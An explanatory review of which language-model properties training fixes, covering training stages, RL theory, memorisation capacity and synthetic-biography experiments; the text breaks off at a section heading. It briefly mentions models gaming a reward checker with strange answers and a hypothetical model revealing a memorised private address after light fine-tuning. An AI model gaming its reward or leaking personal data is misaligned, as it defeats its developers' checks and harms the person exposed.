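# Which properties of a language model are fixed when it is built

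## What happens when a language model is built, and what it means for a property to be fixed

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict text from a very large corpus. They then train it on smaller and more selective material so that it answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and works through problems in steps. A developer who finds something unwelcome in the model, such as a wrong fact, a bias or a dangerous skill, needs to know whether more of the later training can remove it or whether the earlier training has fixed it. The answer depends on the property and on what "fixed" means.

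### From random weights to a finished model

Few developers publish the whole process. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did so in *Olmo 3* for models with 7 and 32 billion weights, releasing the data and the intermediate versions as well as the final models.

Before any training, the Olmo 3 team chose a tokenizer and an architecture. The tokenizer cuts text into words and word fragments called tokens. The team took it from an earlier model and kept it through every stage. The architecture determines how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how each position in a text draws on earlier positions. Olmo 3 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and in three of every four layers a position can draw only on a window of 4,096 tokens. At this point, all the weights were still random numbers.

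Pretraining comes next and takes most of the time. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus holds about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The team raised the share of science and software pages, and gave an example of a sampling rule that discards the worst 40% of pages on a topic and repeats the best 5% seven times. Such choices partly determine how often a fact occurs in the training text. The network processes the corpus in batches. After each batch, an update adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable, and any of the weights can change.

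Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each next token of text held out from training:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

Suppose the held-out text is "The capital of France is Paris." and we score the last three tokens. The model gives "is" a probability of 0.5, "Paris" 0.8 and the full stop 0.25. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386, and their average, the loss, is 0.768. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, as if the model were choosing each time among 2.15 equally likely tokens. If the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.4 and that of the full stop rose to 0.5, the loss would still be 0.768, even though the model would be half as sure of the capital of France. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone which facts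 a model has learned.

Loss figures from different laboratories are also hard to compare. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that perplexity depends on the tokenizer, which is why some researchers prefer bits per byte, a version that divides by the length of the text in bytes. Perplexity also depends on the text used, and OpenAI measured the loss figures it has published on its own internal codebase.

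After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues continued training their models to predict the next token, first on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code, question answering and reasoning, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens weighted towards long documents. This is called mid-training, and it can also change every weight. The first 100 billion tokens were less than 2% of the number the 7-billion-weight model had already been trained on, but they raised its average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Part of that gain came from training on problems similar to those in the tests. For one of the tests in the average, the team had generated 100 new problems modelled on each of its 7,500 training problems.

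Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.25 million of these, with the reasoning steps written out. The objective is still next-token prediction. Developers may update all the weights or, to save money, use a low-rank method that trains only a small set of parameters.

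Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The Olmo team built 200,000 such pairs by taking the better response from a large model and the worse from a very small one. By that stage of training, imitating the better responses alone made the model worse, but it still learned from the contrast between the two.

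In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a checker scores them. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which four pass and earn a reward of 1, and twelve fail and earn 0. The method Ettinger and colleagues used weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, which here is 0.25. Training therefore makes the four successes more likely, with a weight of +0.75, and the twelve failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the team discarded such groups. This type of reinforcement learning can only build on what the model already does occasionally.

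"Now and then" has a standard measure. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the rest, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 5% of samples has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. By the same formula, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success 56% of the time, which is often enough for reinforcement learning. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, its pass@k is zero for every k. Pass@k can be misleading when answers are easy to guess. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random has a pass@64 of almost 100%.

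*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared weights before and after training for ten models and seven algorithms, including preference methods. In some cases only about 5% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning changed a much larger share. The unchanged weights were still free to move, and a small share of several billion weights is still a great many, so the result doesn't show a limit on what post-training can do.

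Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, and no stage resets them. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the sequence as nested functions, with the random weights innermost and post-training outermost.

### Three families of property

A finished model carries statistical traces of its training text, called corpus imprint. These include the frequencies of words and facts, memorised passages, gaps in knowledge, biases and dispositions. For example, a model can recite a famous nursery rhyme word for word but fail on the second verse of an obscure one, because the training text contained thousands of copies of the famous rhyme and perhaps none of the obscure one.

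A representation is a pattern of activity inside the model that stands for a feature of its input or its task. When someone pastes in a paragraph of French, some pattern in the model marks the text as French, and later layers use it to continue in the same language. Users never see this pattern, and researchers have to look inside the model to find it.

Emergent capabilities are abilities that are absent or near chance in smaller models and present in larger or better-trained ones, though how far this depends on the method of measurement is disputed. One such ability is learning from a few examples in the prompt. A model given three product reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and a fourth without a label, supplies the missing label. OpenAI dates this ability to GPT-3, its 2020 model.

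The families overlap. For example, sorting reviews requires some representation of sentiment, which the model learned from text. The families are still worth separating because researchers test them differently, by questioning the model, looking inside it, or comparing models of different sizes, and a result for one family may not apply to another.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

A property is fixed in principle if no further training could change it. For example, the smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 14 gigabytes, while its pretraining corpus would fill about 740 gigabytes even if compressed to one bit per token. No training could therefore make those weights store the whole corpus word for word. Few properties that people worry about are fixed in this way. Showing that a particular bias or skill is fixed in principle requires a proof, with assumptions about which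 weights can change and how much data the trainer has.

Much more often a property is fixed in practice, meaning that the methods in normal use leave it about where it was. Ettinger and colleagues tested their larger reasoning model after each stage of post-training. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, its score rose from 37.0 after supervised fine-tuning to 68.1 after a long run of reinforcement learning. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, its score went from 33.1 to 30.9, with a brief rise to 37.0 in between. The reinforcement learning used problems in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and hardly anything in them could have supplied the missing answers, so the result doesn't show that post-training cannot add facts.

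Developers sometimes fix part of a model deliberately. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes two models in which each layer contains hundreds of sub-networks, called "experts", and a router that sends each token to eight of them. Xiaomi trained the router until the end of mid-training, then froze it to keep reinforcement learning stable. Training did not change the router during that last stage, but the developers could have unfrozen it at any time.

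A property can also be fixed because changing it would take nearly as much computation as training a new model. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took 9.5 days on 512 processors and then 35 days on 1,024, or roughly 40,700 processor-days. Its long reinforcement learning run took 21 days on 224 processors, or about 4,700 processor-days, which is 12% as much. A laboratory that wants a change badly enough will do a run of that size. If the change would take close to 40,700 processor-days, the laboratory might as well train a new model on a better corpus.

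Lastly, a property may be fixed underneath, meaning that training has changed the model's behaviour but a little more training, or a differently worded request, brings the old behaviour back. Tests of outward behaviour are poor at detecting this. When the Olmo team added the special markers that separate turns in a chat to its mid-training data, the model began to include them in its answers, and its score on a test of school arithmetic fell from 49 to 0. The team traced the collapse mainly to the scoring program, which could no longer find the answers, so the score alone was poor evidence that the model had lost the ability.

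Suppose a model has memorised a private person's home address, and preference training teaches it to decline when asked for it. As far as users can tell, ordinary post-training has solved the problem, so the address was not fixed in practice. If fine-tuning on fifty examples about other people's addresses then makes the model reveal it, the address was fixed underneath. It is still not fixed in principle, because further training could overwrite whatever the weights hold. Someone would have to measure how much training that would take and what else it would damage. People who disagree about whether the address "is still in there" may agree on all of this and be using "fixed" in different senses.

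### Where building ends

The stages of training are less distinct than they used to be. About 6% of Olmo 3's main mid-training mix is instruction data and another 8% is written-out reasoning, both of which are commonly used in post-training. In a trial on an earlier version of the mix, including this material while holding the total number of tokens constant raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 before any post-training. A researcher who uses such a model as the baseline for measuring what post-training adds will miss the effect of the similar data it has already been trained on.

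The amount of training data does not separate the phases either. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says that mid-training "lacks a standard definition" and proposes defining it as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. In *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe it by what developers change during it, which is the quality of the data, the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are as training goes on) and the length of text the model can handle. SmolLM3, a small open model, had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.2 trillion of mid-training by the count in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a ratio of 40%, while the ratio for the smaller Olmo 3 model is under 3%. *Priming Base Models for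 Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, as many as in Olmo 3's main mid-training mix.

Reinforcement learning has grown as well. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on it for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model. That is close to the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues give as the cost of training their first 32-billion-weight reasoning model from start to finish, though Xiaomi's model is about thirty times as large. Reinforcement learning's share of computing may keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits scaling curves in which the best fraction of computing to spend on reinforcement learning increases with the total budget.

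Because these stages run together, people draw the line between them where it suits their argument. Ettinger and colleagues count mid-training as part of making the base model. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defines post-training as "everything after the end of most of pretraining", which includes mid-training. It argues that post-training is mostly elicitation, which means making a model reliably show an ability it already has. OpenAI concedes that technical progress can blur the phases, but still separates the creation of a model, whose abilities are hard to predict, from the targeted elicitation that follows.

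From here on, "build time" means the choice of architecture, tokenizer and corpus, plus pretraining. Mid-training counts as a separate stage, and any source that includes it in building is identified. "Base model" means the model before the post-training under study. Many of the base models that laboratories release have already been through mid-training, so experiments on them cannot separate its effects from those of pretraining. The smaller Olmo 3 model, for example, scores 23.5 in mathematics before mid-training and 59.8 after it, so whether "the base model could already do mathematics" depends on which version is tested.

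## What theory says later training can and cannot change

An experiment can show that one kind of later training failed to change a model, but showing that every kind would fail takes a proof, which applies only where its assumptions hold. Most of the theory so far is about reinforcement learning, and several arguments suggest that it can only make a model better at what it could already do. Other arguments are based on the number of layers or weights in a model, or the amount of text used in pretraining.

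### The penalty for moving away from the base model

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward, which grows as the model's answers drift away from those of the base model. Without it, a model may settle on strange answers that happen to satisfy the checker. Let π0(y|x) be the probability that the base model answers prompt x with y, π(y|x) the same probability for the model in training, and r(x,y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

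average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π0) over the answers of the model in training. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. The derivation takes one prompt, treats the probability of each answer as a separate unknown, and sets the derivative of the objective to zero while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. For every answer, this gives

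r(x,y) − β × (ln(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is the same for all answers to the prompt. Solving for π gives

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists had derived it by 2007. Language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

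Suppose a correct answer earns 5β more than a wrong one. Since exp(5) is about 148, the best possible model has 148 times the base model's odds of being correct. If the base model is correct with probability 0.01, that probability rises to about 0.60. If it is correct with probability 0.000001, the probability rises to about 0.00015, or one in 6,700. Whether the same reward and penalty make correct answers common therefore depends on how likely the base model was to give them.

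The difference is one of degree, because the base model gives every answer some probability. A transformer turns its final scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, finite scores never produce a probability of exactly zero. (Some sampling rules discard unlikely tokens, but a developer can switch those off.) A large enough reward or a small enough β will therefore raise any answer's probability as far as the developer wants. Lifting the one-in-a-million answer to 50% takes an advantage of 13.8β instead of 5β, which the developer could get by cutting β by a little under two-thirds. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, in which case the formula sets no limit.

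The formula also predicts poorly what training will preserve. Wu and colleagues prove that when correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor, which is never below 1. A model at the optimum would therefore do at least as well as the base model on every question, for any number of samples. But when they sampled real models up to thousands of times per question, one trained model failed on 175 questions that its base model could solve, and solved only 48 that the base model could not. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that improves its answers to one question can worsen its answers to another.

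### Finding a success to learn from

Even where the optimum gives a correct answer a probability of 60%, the model has to sample that answer during training. If a single sample is correct with probability p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one success in 64 samples is about 0.64%, using the pass@k formula 1 − (1 − p)^64. A developer would need roughly 156 groups of 64 samples to expect one success, and with the method that the Olmo team used, the model would learn nothing about the problem from the other groups. If the model returns to the problem 100 times, for 6,400 samples in all, the chance of a success rises to 47%. For p = 0.000001, the chance after 6,400 samples is only 0.64%.

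It is hard to tell in advance which of these cases a problem belongs to. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.00037 at 95% confidence. A model with a success rate of 0.0001 on a problem would succeed about once every 10,000 samples, a number a laboratory could generate, yet it would fail all 8,192 attempts 44% of the time. The test result would then be the same as for a problem with a success rate of one in a billion, where the first success would take about a billion samples.

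A better algorithm might search more cleverly than by waiting for luck. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how far this could help, and counted two costs separately: the answers that someone has to score and the answers that the model has to generate. They define a coverage coefficient C as the largest value of π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) over all prompts and answers. There are problems on which any algorithm in their framework must generate at least about

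min(C, exp(Rmax/β))

answers, where Rmax is the largest possible reward. If the optimum gives a probability of 50% to an answer that starts at one in a million, C is 500,000 and the second term is about a million, so the algorithm must generate on the order of 500,000 answers. Scoring can be much cheaper. An existing algorithm that encourages the model to try unfamiliar answers needs a number of scores that does not depend on C at all. A weak base model therefore makes reinforcement learning expensive in computation, though not necessarily in feedback.

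The proof covers a simple class of models in which the features are fixed and training changes only how much weight each one gets. It also assumes that the answers used in training are sampled from the model. It doesn't cover solutions written by a person or a stronger model, because supervised fine-tuning makes a supplied solution more probable however rarely the model would have written it. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and the same set of problems. Supervised fine-tuning kept or widened the range of solved questions on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. The sampling barrier therefore limits reinforcement learning, and a developer with good worked solutions can avoid it by fine-tuning on them.

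### Building long solutions from short steps

Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, the computation required can depend on how well the base model covers each next token instead of each whole answer. This difference matters because a long solution can be very improbable even when none of its steps is. If each of ten steps has a 60% chance of success, all ten succeed only 0.6% of the time, compared with 60% of the time if each step has a 95% chance.

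Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use this arithmetic to argue that reinforcement learning can create new capabilities. They offer no theorem about training. Their theory is a product rule,

P(whole problem) ≈ P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(step M)

which assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. In their own example, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time and so solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Training that raises each step to 70% raises the whole to 17%.

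The rule greatly weakens the earlier calculation. Ten steps at 25% each have a joint probability of about one in a million, and rewarding the whole solution with an advantage of 5β would raise it only to 0.015%. If the developer instead trains each step separately, with the same advantage and β, each step rises from 25% to 98%, and all ten succeed together 82% of the time. Successes are also easy to find, since before training the model already gets each step right in a quarter of its samples.

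To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented four algebraic systems that would not have appeared in pretraining data. In one of them, each element is three letters, and two elements are combined by adding them letter by letter, with A counting as 0, so ABC combined with BBB gives BCD. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 12,800 problems with a single operation each, and tested them on 800 problems that chain two to five operations. Most of these models had already been through post-training, so the experiment measures what a further round of reinforcement learning adds. Before this training, models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. Afterwards, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of the step success rates also predicted success on whole problems, with correlations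 between 0.69 and 0.96. At the lower end, the product accounts for only about half of the variation.

Failing 128 times in a row is compatible with a true success rate of 2.3%. A problem with a success rate of 2% would be solved at least once in 73% of groups of 64 samples, so ordinary reinforcement learning on the long problems might have solved some of these problems too. The experiment gives good evidence that training on single steps carries over to chains of steps, but not that it solves problems that no other method could. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

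People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the result is a new capability or elicitation. Wang and colleagues count a capability as new if the model goes from practically never solving a problem to solving it regularly. Someone who looks at the individual steps, all of which the model could already sometimes do, will call the same result elicitation.

Developers can often check only final answers, not single steps. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove when checking final answers is enough. In their mathematical model, a language model chooses one operation at each step from a fixed set, and training changes only how often it chooses each. For every step and operation they define a ratio: the chance of a correct final answer if the model chooses that operation, divided by the chance if it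 doesn't. If the right operation at step three leads to a correct answer 40% of the time and the alternatives do so 20% of the time, the ratio is 2, and training makes the right operation more likely. If the ratio were below 1, training would make it less likely.

Suppose further that at every step the right operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong one a ratio below 1, and that this stays true as the model improves. The theorem then guarantees success with high probability after about

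C × (1 + 1/α) × S² × ln(S/m) / m²

updates. Here C is a constant, S is the number of steps, and m is the smaller of two numbers: the failure rate that the developer will accept, and the base model's lowest probability of choosing a right operation. Doubling the length of the solution a little more than quadruples the number of updates, which is far better than the exponential growth that the product rule might lead one to expect.

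However, the theorem counts updates, not samples. Barzilai and colleagues train only on successful answers and let the model keep trying until it produces one. If an answer takes ten steps, the model has a 25% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake ruins the answer, the first success would take about a million attempts. The sampling barrier therefore remains, but it is much lower if the model can recover from mistakes. If each wrong step ruins the answer only half the time, the initial chance of success is 0.625^10, or about one in 110. Barzilai and colleagues argue that reasoning problems usually allow such recovery, since language models often reach a correct answer despite some wrong steps.

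For parity problems, training time grows exponentially with the length of the input. The input is a row of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the task is to multiply together a hidden selection of them. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, so a nearly right selection scores no better than one that is far off. For a base model that chooses at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or one in 524,288 for 20 numbers.

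Reinforcement learning on a poor base model can also end with a low success rate even when successes are frequent during training. Barzilai and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the right operation at both steps always succeeds and the wrong operation at both steps succeeds half the time. Training ends with a success rate of 100% if the base model chooses the right operation more than a third of the time, but only 50% if the model chooses it less than a third of the time, no matter how long training runs. A little supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions could move a model across that threshold, so the base model fixes the outcome only if the developer uses reinforcement learning alone.

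These proofs assume that a model has a fixed set of operations, so they cannot settle whether reinforcement learning creates new ones. The assumption rests partly on experiments and partly on how large networks behave when training changes their weights only slightly, which is as if they were reweighting features they already have. That approximation becomes less reliable with longer training and larger updates.

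### Depth and written reasoning

Developers choose the number of layers before training, and ordinary post-training doesn't change it. A transformer runs through its layers once to produce each token, so the number of computations it can do in sequence for that token is the same however long the prompt is. Theorists have identified classes of problems that no such network can solve at every input length. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Transformers also have trouble with state tracking, such as working out where each of five cups ends up after a long series of swaps.

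No change to the weights can add depth to a single pass. But a model can do more steps of computation by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. If it writes down the order of the cups after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. Barzilai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for as many steps as it writes. Post-training that teaches a model to write out its reasoning can therefore extend what it computes. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

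A transformer may also learn a task on short inputs and fail on longer ones. Veitsman and colleagues asked whether large-scale pretraining fixes this, using simple retrieval and copying tasks. In one example, the model is given the string "k 7 m 7 p" and the query "7", and must return the character after the first 7, which is m, or after the last 7, which is p. The theory uses a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Earlier researchers had proved, for an idealised form of training, that if a task has a program in this language, a transformer trained on short inputs will also manage longer ones. Experiments suggest that the transformer will fail on longer inputs if no such program exists. Veitsman and colleagues prove that a program exists for the task with the first 7 but not for the task with the last 7. They also prove that the same is true when the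 model must return the character before the 7 instead of the one after it.

They then tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion weights. Every model was better at retrieving the token to the right of a given token than the one to the left. The theory predicts no such asymmetry, so it must come from pretraining. The models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even when characters repeated, a case for which no program exists. But they made mistakes when copying passages of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text, and nearly all of these mistakes began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different parts of the passage.

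Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Fine-tuning largely removed the asymmetry between left and right, which was a bias left by pretraining. Accuracy stayed perfect on every task that has a program but fell on every task that has none, because the architecture sets a limit that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning overcame.

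That limit concerns only whether a skill carries over to inputs longer than those seen in training, since a transformer can do all of these tasks at any given length. Training on longer inputs should raise the length at which the model fails, perhaps beyond anything a user would type, and a model that can call a copying program doesn't need the skill at all. The fine-tuning experiment covers only one, fairly small model. The formal guarantee applies to an older way of encoding token positions, and only experiments support extending it to the method that Llama and Qwen use.

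### How much the weights can hold

Storage is limited too. The smaller Olmo 3 model's weights take up 14 gigabytes, but only part of that is usable for remembering text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a 7-billion-weight model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

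Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, find that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, counting stored information of every kind. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a correct completion doesn't prove that a model has memorised the text. For example, a model can complete "17 + 5 =" without having seen that sum. Morris and colleagues therefore trained models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights on uniformly random data, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorising it. The amount the models memorised rose to a plateau, which gives the figure of 3.6 bits. The figure of 2 bits counts only the information in the facts, but a model that learns facts from sentences also has to learn the sentences' form. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two figures as the ends of a plausible range.

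The range may be too narrow. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and much smaller transformers, and found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per weight. The smallest of these transformers stored only about 4,900 bits. Capacity per weight seems to depend on the data, the size of the model and the details of training. Rounding the weights after training can also reduce it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each weight to 8 bits left capacity intact, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

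At the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller Olmo 3 model could memorise about 3 gigabytes, which is less than half a percent of its pretraining corpus even if each token carries only one bit of information. This total is fixed in principle for a network of that size, but training can change which facts it includes by overwriting one with another. Capacity is unlikely to stop a developer from adding facts. A million new facts of 50 bits each would take up 50 million bits, about 0.4% of the 14 billion that Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate allows. Too little repetition is a more likely obstacle, because their estimate is for facts that a model has seen 1,000 times, and a fine-tuning set might contain each fact only a few times.

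### The pull of the larger dataset

If a model can't keep everything it learns, what it keeps might depend on how much text of each kind it was trained on. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) build a theory on this idea in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that after fine-tuning, a model tends to return towards the distribution it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. If they are right, post-training leaves much of what it appears to change intact.

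The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log2(p) bits to encode, so better prediction produces a shorter file. For example, "Paris" takes 0.32 bits at a probability of 0.8 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. To simplify the analysis, Ji and colleagues assume that every token is a 0 or a 1 and represent each dataset as a tree whose branches are the possible continuations, each with a probability. They assume that a model captures the tree down to a certain depth, which increases with the model's size, and that the probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences account for most of the total. They also assume that the model compresses all the datasets pooled together.

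When a model is trained on a large pretraining set, a small fine-tuning set and an even smaller set of new data, it gets worse at compressing the first two as the new set grows. According to the theorem, its performance deteriorates faster on the fine-tuning set than on the pretraining set, by a factor on the order of the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large, the fine-tuned behaviour decays about 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

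The weakest of these assumptions is that the pretraining corpus and the new data form a single pool, because a real model is trained on the corpus first and the new data last, and neural networks often lose older material when they train on something new. A few hundred new examples would have almost no effect in a pool of trillions of tokens, but they can change a real model's behaviour at once, as they did in Ji and colleagues' own experiments.

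In the first of those experiments, they fine-tuned Llama models in three stages and saved a version after each. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and the reverse. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. Some gaps were wide (0.159 against 0.202) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions also use different target texts, so part of the gap may only mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

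In the second experiment, which is closer to what worries developers, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples performed better at first, but then declined faster and levelled off at a lower point. The initial decline was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

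These results fit the theory, but they have another possible explanation. The negative examples taught the models the opposite of what they had just learned, which could have lowered the score without returning the models to their pretrained behaviour. Training on neutral text would be a better test, because a drift back towards the old behaviour would then be hard to explain without the theory.

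If the ratio of pretraining data to fine-tuning data does govern how long the effects of fine-tuning last, developers can change that ratio by fine-tuning on more data. For a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens gives a ratio of 590,000, while fine-tuning on 100 billion, which at least one team has done, gives a ratio of 59. By the theorem, behaviour learned from the larger fine-tuning dataset should be about 10,000 times as durable. The second experiment is too small to show whether this is true, since its largest set of positive examples had only 10,000 entries.

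## Experiments on models trained from scratch with known data

Proofs about later training rest on assumptions about what the base model has already learned, and for most released models nobody can check those assumptions. A model that correctly answers "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" may have learned the answer from a biography, or it may have been trained on a quiz page with the same question and answer. Searching the corpus for the question can't rule out the second possibility, because the question could also have appeared in French or with garbled grammar.

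Some researchers write the training text themselves, or mix invented material into an ordinary corpus, and train models on it from random weights, so they know everything relevant that the models have seen. If they change one feature of the text and train another model in the same way, they can attribute any difference between the two models to that change. This isolates the effect of pretraining more cleanly than any study of a finished model can.

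However, each comparison requires a new training run, so the models are small, with 4 million to 4 billion weights in the three main studies. The tasks also have to be simple enough for a program to generate and grade. These experiments can show that an effect exists and what causes it, but not how large it is in a much bigger model trained on ordinary text.

### Facts seen in only one wording

Before they estimated how many bits a weight can store, Allen-Zhu and Li asked when a model can use what it has stored. For a 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models*, they invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. A program turned these into six-sentence biographies, with the sentences always in the same order. In one, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and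 worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

They pretrained a model with 124 million weights on the biographies alone, going through them 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The training data included the biographies of the people in the test, but no questions about them.

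After pretraining, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights then taught it to answer almost every question about the first half of the people, but it averaged only 9.7% on the other half. More than half of that average came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name in the biographies and which the model got right 33% of the time. A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes, although it had nearly 7,000 weights for each person, so a lack of space or repetition doesn't explain the result. Low-rank fine-tuning, which disturbs the stored biographies less, helped only slightly.

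Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the pretraining text and repeated the same fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text for each person | Accuracy on people left out of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why variety helps, they used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict an attribute from the model's activity at one position in the text. The model stays frozen, except for a small adjustment to how it encodes the input tokens. Because the classifier can do little more than add up weighted values, it succeeds only if the model has already computed the attribute by that point.

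In the model trained on single biographies, the probe predicted Anya's employer about 2% of the time, which is close to guessing, at every position until the one directly before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked Meta to everything that came before it rather than to Anya herself, as if it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works there. Such a rule predicts the text well, because a birth date and a city almost always identify one person. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities, or about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people. But a question contains only the name, so the model can't use the rule to answer it.

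When the order of the sentences varies, only the name reliably comes before the employer. In the model trained on five shuffled biographies, the probe predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. Another probe, which was given only the person's name, did about as well as fine-tuning across the versions of the corpus. Where the probe failed, fine-tuning the whole model also failed to reach the information, so the problem was not just that the information was stored in a form the probe couldn't decode.

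The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, a model that saw only one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. However, about 80% of the training entries in that experiment were questions and answers, far more than in any ordinary corpus.

A model's ability to retrieve a fact can also depend on how other facts are presented in its training data. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the extra text had to resemble the original biographies. This may partly explain why models trained on the web can answer questions about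 people who appear there only a few times.

Question-and-answer training could not make the facts in the single biographies usable, so in that sense they were fixed in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning is often too late to solve the problem, and they recommend rewriting rare but important material before pretraining. They did not try continuing pretraining on reworded biographies. A developer who still has the original text could do that, though it would amount to teaching the facts again.

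### Later work on varied wording

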